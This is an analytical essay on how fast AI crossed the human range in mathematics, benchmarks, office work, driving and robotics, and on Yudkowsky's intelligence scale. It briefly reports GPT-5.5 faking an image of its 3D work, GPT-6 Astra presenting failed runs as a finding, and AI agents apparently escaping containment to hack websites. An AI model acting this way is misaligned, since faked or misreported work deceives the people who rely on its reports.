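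METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50%, because the 80% trend is very similar. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes this for real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which AI would close in a year and a half if its horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October 2026.

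Naam's comparison is the most direct challenge to METR's growth rate, but it covers only four months at one company, and Naam calculated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores instead of using METR's measurements. Some staff requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one request in five were impossible regardless of length, the 80% horizon would stay near zero however capable the models became. A 50% horizon for the same internal work would be much less affected, and its growth could be compared more fairly with METR's.

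## How fast did AI go from school problems to open problems in mathematics?

METR is running out of tasks long enough for the best models. Mathematics has a much wider range of difficulty, from sums a child can do to questions nobody had answered in 150 years. AI went from about the level of a ten-year-old to solving well-known open problems in under five years, whereas programs took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess and Go.

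### From word problems to olympiad gold

The usual starting point is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in October 2021. Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. OpenAI's best system solved 55% of the problems, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on a sample. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023.

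MATH, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues released in March 2021, contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. On a small sample, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best model at the time scored 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, much sooner than forecasters had expected, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a subset of the problems in September 2024.

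The problems and answers in both collections are public, so models may have seen some of them in training. The olympiad largely avoids this by setting six new problems each year. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of them and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, and some students did better. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI that basically every leading model had reached gold on the latest olympiad.

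FrontierMath was meant to be much harder. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on 23 of them. The average team solved 19%, the teams together solved 35%, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. The time limit kept the human scores low, because a single problem can take a specialist days. By late 2026, leading models had nearly saturated even FrontierMath's hardest tier.

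### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, although it may find an answer that everybody else has overlooked. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 entries on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. People had already solved some of them years earlier.

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), a language model first solved a fairly famous problem on 20 May 2026. The problem was Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions or substantial progress on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations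 of fluid flow and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

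An AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture followed three weeks later. Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991 that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time. People had proved this in two dimensions in 2019, and the AI proof covers every dimension. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. People had settled that conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October.

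The same announcement covered Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The Millennium problem requires constructing the theory rigorously in four dimensions and then proving that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's computer-checked proof completes the construction, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The mass gap was still unproven in late November.

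### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. One of the October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Before that, nobody had ruled out zeros in more than a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip.

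These limits determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate:

error with zeros up to 7/8: roughly x^(7/8)

error with all zeros on the line: roughly x^(1/2)

For primes below 10^24, the October result allows an error of about 10^21. The full hypothesis allows about 10^12, which is a billion times smaller.

The full proof came 45 days after the October release. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found it with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

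This result is a less pure measure of AI ability than the October papers because Alpöge contributed to the proof himself. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People may also have been able to solve the problem without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months earlier with other mathematicians, who were still working through it in late November.

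On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the same smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture.

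### How long was the crossing?

The intervals between milestones were short throughout:

| Kind of problem | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | nearly level with children, October 2021 | 92% correct, March 2023 | 1 year 5 months |
| MATH | above the doctoral student, June 2022 | above the gold medallist, September 2024 | 2 years 3 months |
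| Olympiad | one point short of gold, July 2024 | gold, July 2025 | 1 year |
| Open problems | unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 6 months |

AI took four years and seven months to get from the children's level to the unit distance conjecture. That may be too early an endpoint for reaching the top of the human range, because most mathematicians who solve open problems are not the best in the world. The October 2026 release is a better endpoint, since it covered most broad areas of mathematics and Leech and colleagues judged at least three of its results to be worthy of a Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize. With that endpoint, AI took five years to cross the human range. Using the Riemann hypothesis instead adds only another month or two.

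The choice of starting point matters far more. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT could solve some algebra word problems written in a restricted form of English. Counting from STUDENT gives a crossing time of 62 years, longer than in chess. The later date seems fairer, because STUDENT handled only sentences that fitted its patterns and would probably have failed most of the problems the children solved. AI spent decades below the human range in mathematics and then crossed it quickly, much as it did in image recognition.

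### Counting the famous problems

Individual successes are a poor measure of speed, because people remember them better than failures and companies choose which ones to announce. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved and when. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

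Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year. The recent rate of 64 a year is at least 68 times the earlier average and 16 times the earlier record.

An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, provides a rough check. It collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when people proposed and resolved them, and estimated that a notable conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 21 of 100 open problems in 34 years, which fits djbinder's comparison, and an average of about a third of a problem in six months. AI Impacts warned that various biases probably distort its estimate, but no plausible correction would raise the expected number of solutions in six months from a third to 32.

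Counting mentions favours old problems and those that many other results depend on, and it gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the hundredth problem on the list. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, using language models to judge which of two problems matters more. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 in OpenAI's October release alone. The two lists probably overlap a good deal, but the large number of solutions doesn't seem to depend on how the problems are chosen.

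djbinder also tested the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which might require more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In the October release the share was 21%.

The count is good evidence of a sudden jump, but it isn't enough to estimate a growth rate. At 32 solved every six months, the other 68 problems would run out in just over a year, and they are likely to be harder on average than those already solved.

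### Why mathematics moved so fast

The first advantage is that a computer can check a proof, while nobody has a comparable way to check a business plan or a history essay. With Lean, a person states the theorem in code, the model writes the proof, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. This can be quick. For example, the October theorem about the zeros takes nine lines to state and uses a standard library's definition of the function.

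A reliable checker also lets a system train on problems that no person has solved. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by translating about a million problems into formal language and having it try to prove or disprove them. It then trained further on each success. During the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof also generated variations of the hardest problems and practised on those until it could solve the originals. Generated problems give mathematics programs something like the unlimited practice that chess and Go programs get by playing against themselves.

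Developers can also make many attempts at once and discard the failures. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a proof, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. Without a checker, somebody would have to read all 300 to find it. Repeated attempts help less if attempts at one problem tend to fail for the same reason, as they do on METR's software tasks. Developers can avoid this by trying many different problems. The website Left to Solve lists more than 57,000 of them and lets anyone set an AI agent to work on one.

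OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 October results, a success rate of 9%, or 6% counting only those it described as fully solved. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that in August OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it tried, and a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that 1% to 5% had succeeded. Each October result averaged about three hours of computing. At that rate, 4,000 attempts would take 500 days in sequence but could all finish in an afternoon if run in parallel.

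Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, though a few results, including the one on the Riemann function's zeros, probably took much more computing. Only 9% of attempts succeeded, so if failed attempts cost the same, each success cost $1,100 to $11,000. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but the low success rate means that AI is still far from solving whichever problem someone needs solved.

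### Is solving problems the whole job?

Mathematicians also choose questions, invent definitions, build theories and explain them to one another. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes research as many hours of working through examples, guessing at intermediate results, finding out why they are wrong and "carving out the right definitions". Someone who pastes a listed problem into a model skips nearly all of this, and another mathematician has already found a question worth asking.

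Good open problems are scarcer than they seem. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach nobody anything. He compares the shortage to running out of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean.

The AI results are weakest as explanations. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the October release that apparently almost none of its proofs were yet understood by any human. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis was worse, passing 250,000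 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The models sometimes create new ideas as well as search for existing ones. The Unique Games proof relies on a new kind of code, which Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer said he was stunned to find a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The October papers also build on one another's results, which is at least part of building a theory. The proof about equations with fractional solutions, a version of a question that David Hilbert asked in 1900, depends on two other new theorems from the same release, and four papers cite the result on the Riemann function's zeros.

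Some of the emphasis on solved problems comes from mathematicians themselves. Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, admits in *Slow Maths* (2026) that the profession celebrated people for their technical skill and number of publications, and welcomed a cash prize for a short list of problems. But people who solved such problems usually understood their solutions and could teach them to others. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an AI problem-solving contest at Caltech, argues that AI companies leave the work of understanding and teaching solutions, along with much of the checking, to unpaid mathematicians.

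No benchmark measures how well AI chooses questions or develops theories, so the five-year crossing time applies only to problems that someone has already stated. A fair test might mix new conjectures and definitions from models with human ones, and see which ones specialists take up without knowing the source. If good problems run short, as Tao fears, how fast AI can keep solving them will also depend on who can pose new ones.

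## How do the rates differ in computer use, office work, driving and robotics, and why?

AI took about five years to cross the human range in solving mathematical problems, but it is still far behind people at other kinds of work. AI can be behind in a field and still be improving quickly there. Suppose AI can handle 100-minute tasks in one field and two-minute tasks in another, and both lengths double every four months. The second field needs between five and six doublings to reach 100 minutes, so it stays just under two years behind as long as those rates hold. A field with a longer doubling time than the first would fall further behind every year.

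### Time horizons outside software

METR first measured time horizons by giving software and research tasks to people and models. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the measure to other fields without new experiments. METR chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many leading models.

The human times are rough estimates. For competition mathematics, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For a programming benchmark, he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.

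Most public scores are a single percentage for a whole benchmark, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. Where METR had separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, it chose the horizon and slope that fitted them best. Otherwise it assumed the average slope from its software tasks, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then chose the horizon that would produce the overall score.

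For example, suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take people five minutes and the other half take 20. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of ten minutes. A model that scores 90% has a horizon of two and a half hours, although the benchmark contains nothing longer than 20 minutes. If the true slope were twice as steep, the same 90% would mean a horizon of 48 minutes. When METR tried the shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%.

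In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they operated a computer through its screen or a web browser, but grew at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other areas.

OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, consists of simple tasks in ordinary programs. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people complete about 73% of them, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of the failures they examined, so the models often chose the right action but missed the button. Inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, because horizons were also short on WebArena,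 where models can read a web page's underlying structure.

If the horizon for computer use was about two minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had set a new record for computer and browser use. That report is consistent with continued growth but isn't precise enough to confirm the rate.

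METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But people tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect AI to acquire soon. The benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

Some tasks don't have a meaningful time horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend held for longer videos, its success rate would fall below 50% only beyond 1,000 minutes. But a person can skip through a long video to find the answer, so this doesn't mean the model could do 16 hours of human work.

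### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested AI on entire freelance jobs. They collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was 29 hours and $633.

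An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what the professional delivered. The agent passes if its work fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators give a single overall judgement, because in early trials some designs met every item on a checklist and still looked unprofessional. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time.

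The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

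The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is about a 27-fold increase in the ratio of passes to failures, which is close to the yearly rate on ARC-AGI, one of the steeper benchmarks. But this depends a lot on one model. The next-best models scored 21%, and with that score the ratio would have grown only tenfold.

Better test conditions account for some of the early rise. For its later tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 per project. A company using an AI agent could provide all of this, so the higher scores are realistic, but they overstate how much the underlying models improved.

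Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of its crude 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are weak at using such software.

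The projects also have no usable time horizon, because agents did no worse on those that took professionals longer. Models can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. METR's curve relies on longer tasks being harder for models, which is roughly true in software but not across freelance work.

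### Office work

A pass rate of 41% doesn't mean that AI can replace 41% of remote workers. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical work, conversations with the client or a long wait for results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests rise, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do a whole job.

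Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work show how large that gap can be. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

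In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader would have had to check how Astra set up the experiment to find the mistake. The models were generally better at programming and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement.

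In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the newest models also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them tends to understate progress.

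*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of office work, in which experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. The study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it leaves out the work where AI is likely to be furthest behind.

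### Driving

The slowest progress in METR's comparison was in Tesla's driver-assistance system, whose horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR took the average distance between disengagements, the points at which the system stops driving and a person takes over, from surveys and tracking apps. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures are equally likely at every moment, then:

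50% horizon = ln(2) × average time between failures

A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements therefore has a horizon of 69 minutes. A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows by about 50% a year, compared with eightfold for one that doubles every four months. The figures could be biased if owners use the system only where they expect it to work well.

METR acknowledged that Waymo's driverless taxis were probably far ahead of Tesla's cars, but Waymo did not publish the data needed for the same calculation. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so they travelled between five and six times as far per injury crash.

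In 2017 Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that self-driving cars were worse drivers than a competent adult. If he was right, the best cars went from that level to well above the average driver in nine years at most. They may not have passed the best human drivers yet. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a careful driver has far fewer crashes than average.

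On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. These failures fit Alexander's suggestion that the cars' abilities were very uneven, since a car with a much better crash record than a human driver can still misinterpret a roadblock that a learner driver would recognise at once.

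### Robots

Much less is known about the rate of progress in robotics. METR drew on RLBench, in which a simulated robot arm does household jobs, and used the length of recorded demonstrations as the human times. Anthropic's November announcement described "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", and *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) also listed robotics among the model's main improvements. Neither account is enough to estimate a doubling time or make a comparison with a skilled human hand.

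Robotics tests also measure different things. A language model can do well on some by planning a robot's movements or writing its control program, but picking up a wet plate also depends on the robot's fingers, sensors and motors. AI could therefore improve at planning as fast as it does at software without robots becoming reliable at handling objects.

Practice is slower with real equipment too. If each attempt takes a minute, one robot arm working day and night would need nearly two years to make a million attempts. A developer can simulate the same million attempts on many computers at once, but then has to make sure that what the system learned still works with real friction, lighting and worn parts.

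### Learning an unfamiliar game

Epoch AI designed EBR-bench to test whether AI can improve with practice, as people often do. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and the player can complete up to 21 objectives. Models are allowed to take notes between playthroughs.

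In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), leading models' scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Players lose time mainly through fatigue, which uses up their cards. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, random play takes 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Newer models scored somewhat better than older ones, but only because they played better from the start.

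The result was out of date within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that the best models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. Epoch measures learning by comparing a model's score after a run of ten playthroughs with its score after a run of two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the longer run in one setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Earlier differences had been around zero or negative.

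GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump. According to Epoch AI, it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, so this was a legitimate discovery, but Epoch banned the card because it lets players avoid much of the game. Extra practice still adds little beyond a certain point. Epoch stopped running 18 playthroughs per model because they cost much more than ten and made hardly any difference.

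An outside auditor, Generality Labs, thought Epoch's setup made it harder for models to show what they could learn. It found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch declined to make models reorganise their notes because keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. The scores are therefore better evidence about how models learn without such help than about how much a well-designed system could learn.

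### Why some fields move faster

The common explanation that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and software, is incomplete. Checkable answers help a great deal if developers train on them, but AI can also improve without them, and they don't guarantee progress. The Remote Labor Index rose quickly even though human evaluators have to judge its projects and an AI judge overestimated the results by a factor of two to three. Better programming may have helped, because an agent can write code to produce a 3D model or an animation. On EBR-bench, a program can count completed objectives, yet models didn't learn from their scores in July.

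The board game results fit an explanation based on training data better. Epoch attributed the poor scores in July to models' dependence on what they saw in training, and thought focused training would probably help. Models improved much faster at Slay the Spire, a better-known strategy game. *The Epoch Brief* reports that within six months they went from struggling to win to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. The comparison is suggestive, but the games differ in other ways. Models also later improved at Earthborne Rangers, which shows that a lack of familiar examples isn't a lasting barrier.

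Data alone does not explain the rate of progress in driving. Tesla can collect recordings from its customers' cars, so it has far more examples of ordinary driving than a person could learn from. But it lacks examples of rare situations, such as a patrol car blocking a freeway, and most additional miles contain none.

The harm from errors matters more here, and it affects both how good a system must be and how fast it improves. Suppose people have one serious crash in every 10,000 hours of driving, and an unsupervised system would have one every hour. To match them, the system's average time between crashes would have to double about 13 times. That would take 22 years at Tesla's rate, or between four and five years if it doubled every four months. A programming agent that fails once an hour can already be useful, because someone can discard its bad work. Dangerous errors also limit practice,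 since a developer can't let a real car crash thousands of times to learn from the results.

Physical equipment probably slows driving and robotics for similar reasons, but it cannot explain why computer use was two years behind software in 2025, because both take place entirely on a computer. AI systems were specifically weak at the vision and control needed to click on the right part of a screen. The similar doubling times suggest that this weakness delayed progress but did not slow it afterwards.

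Investment is the least convincing explanation on its own. Driving has attracted serious money for much longer than language models have, yet cars improved slowly, although Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. Investment seems to speed progress most when attempts are cheap and developers can quickly tell which ones succeeded. Investment in one field can also improve performance in others. Improvements in general models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra raised performance on many of the Remote Labor Index's 23 categories of work together, so their developers did not need a separate model for each category.

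The best-supported conclusion is that progress is fast where practice is easy, safe and gives clear results, and slow where systems must be very reliable in the physical world. Driving is the main evidence that the need for reliability slows progress, but the two companies' records come from different systems measured in different ways. Reliable figures for robots would be a good test, because many household and warehouse tasks are physical but rarely dangerous. If robots improved at these tasks as fast as models improve at software, the harm errors can cause would seem a better explanation than physical equipment for the slow progress in driving.

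### No single date for human level

These differences make it hard to say when AI reaches human level. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers a fairly modest definition of AGI as AI that is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most complete jobs. Mollick concludes that Fable 5.2 almost meets it, but calls the result "Jagged AGI" because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

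The date of human-level AI depends heavily on whether the definition requires expert performance in most kinds of work or in all of them. Suppose there are ten equally important kinds, and AI reaches expert level in a different one each year from 2024 to 2033. Human-level AI then arrives in 2029 if the definition requires most of them and in 2033 if it requires all, so people who agree about every measurement can still give dates four years apart. If AI improves at the last kind of work at the rate of Tesla's driving system, and at the others at the rate seen in software, the gap could easily be more than a decade.

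Averaging across tasks doesn't solve the problem. The best models met 65% of Epoch's requirements but produced no work that Epoch would have accepted unchanged. If a job needs ten skills and AI has mastered nine, a person still has to supply the tenth, so AI may save less than nine-tenths of the time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference in horizon means a delay of a little over three years if horizons double every four months, or nearly 17 years if they double every 20 months.

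## Does the evidence fit the village idiot to Einstein scale?

Any test of Yudkowsky's scale that uses dates depends on which system counts as the village idiot and which achievement counts as Einstein. In 2025, Yudkowsky suggested a starting point and conceded that the two minds were further apart than he had thought.

### The concession

An X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the tiny gap "was completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but said that the distance made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in May and September 2024. He also said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had offered against him.

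Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, was glad of the admission but thought it overdue. He called the scale the most obvious way in which Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been "super wrong" about AI, and complained that they had never publicly reckoned with it. Another reader asked what evidence he meant, since the 2008 essay was about how much intelligence is possible above the human level. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy to take Yudkowsky as admitting a mistake about how long, hard or expensive it is to get from one level to another. Yudkowsky then replied that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", so Shlegeris had read him correctly the first time.

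The concession is therefore about calendar time, not about the claim that there is a lot of room above Einstein. Yudkowsky had similarly described GPT-4 in a 2023 interview as "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. His explanation was that an AI with all its abilities is much easier to imagine than one with only some of them.

The size of Yudkowsky's mistake depends on what he had expected. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered the claim as being that AI would go within days, weeks or months from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity. The former employee thought many of the group's other predictions made sense only on that assumption. At the other extreme, one defender of the scale would still call the curve nearly vertical if AI took another ten years and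 two theoretical breakthroughs to get from village idiot to Einstein. By that standard, hardly any result could count against the scale.

### Thirty months

Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. Counting back that far from 2025 gives 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. But AI had not reached Einstein's level by 2025, so five and a quarter years could not be the full time needed to go from village idiot to Einstein.

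The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November 2026, makes a good endpoint because people had chosen it in advance. Snider (2026) points out in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Yudkowsky had named it as a dangerous threshold. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky said that after earlier results one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

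The proof came 30 months after GPT-4o and 26 months after o1. Thirty months is about 130 weeks, or 22,000 hours. If "weeks" means about a month, then a prediction that AI would cross the human range in "weeks or hours" was too short by a factor of thirty or more. But Yudkowsky used those words for an AI that redesigns itself, and people still led the development of these models.

Alexander had used the same theorem to illustrate a hard takeoff in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. If GPT-2 was roughly as capable as a chimp, as one reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested in 2023, then AI took 93 months to get from a chimp's level to the proof, more than ninety times as long as in Alexander's example, and longer from a cow's level. The month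 was only an example, though, because Alexander defined a hard takeoff by how sharply ability rises with research progress, not by calendar time.

The last stage did go quickly. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though Claude did raise the share of the function's zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. That is not much longer than Alexander's month, but it began with AI that had already solved a Millennium Problem. As with AlphaGo's six months, the length of the final stage is a misleading guide to how long the whole crossing took.

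There was also plenty of warning. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even cautious computer scientists would have named two signs to expect before any AI takeover: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems. Aaronson thinks both have now happened, and dates the earliest signs to AlphaGo, ten years earlier. He takes this as a reason for alarm, but the sceptics' view that warnings would come first has so far been more accurate than the idea of a sudden leap by a project in a basement.

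### From chimp to idiot, and from idiot to Einstein

The diagram also implies that an AI moving along the line at a steady speed should take far longer to get from the chimp to the village idiot than from the village idiot to Einstein.

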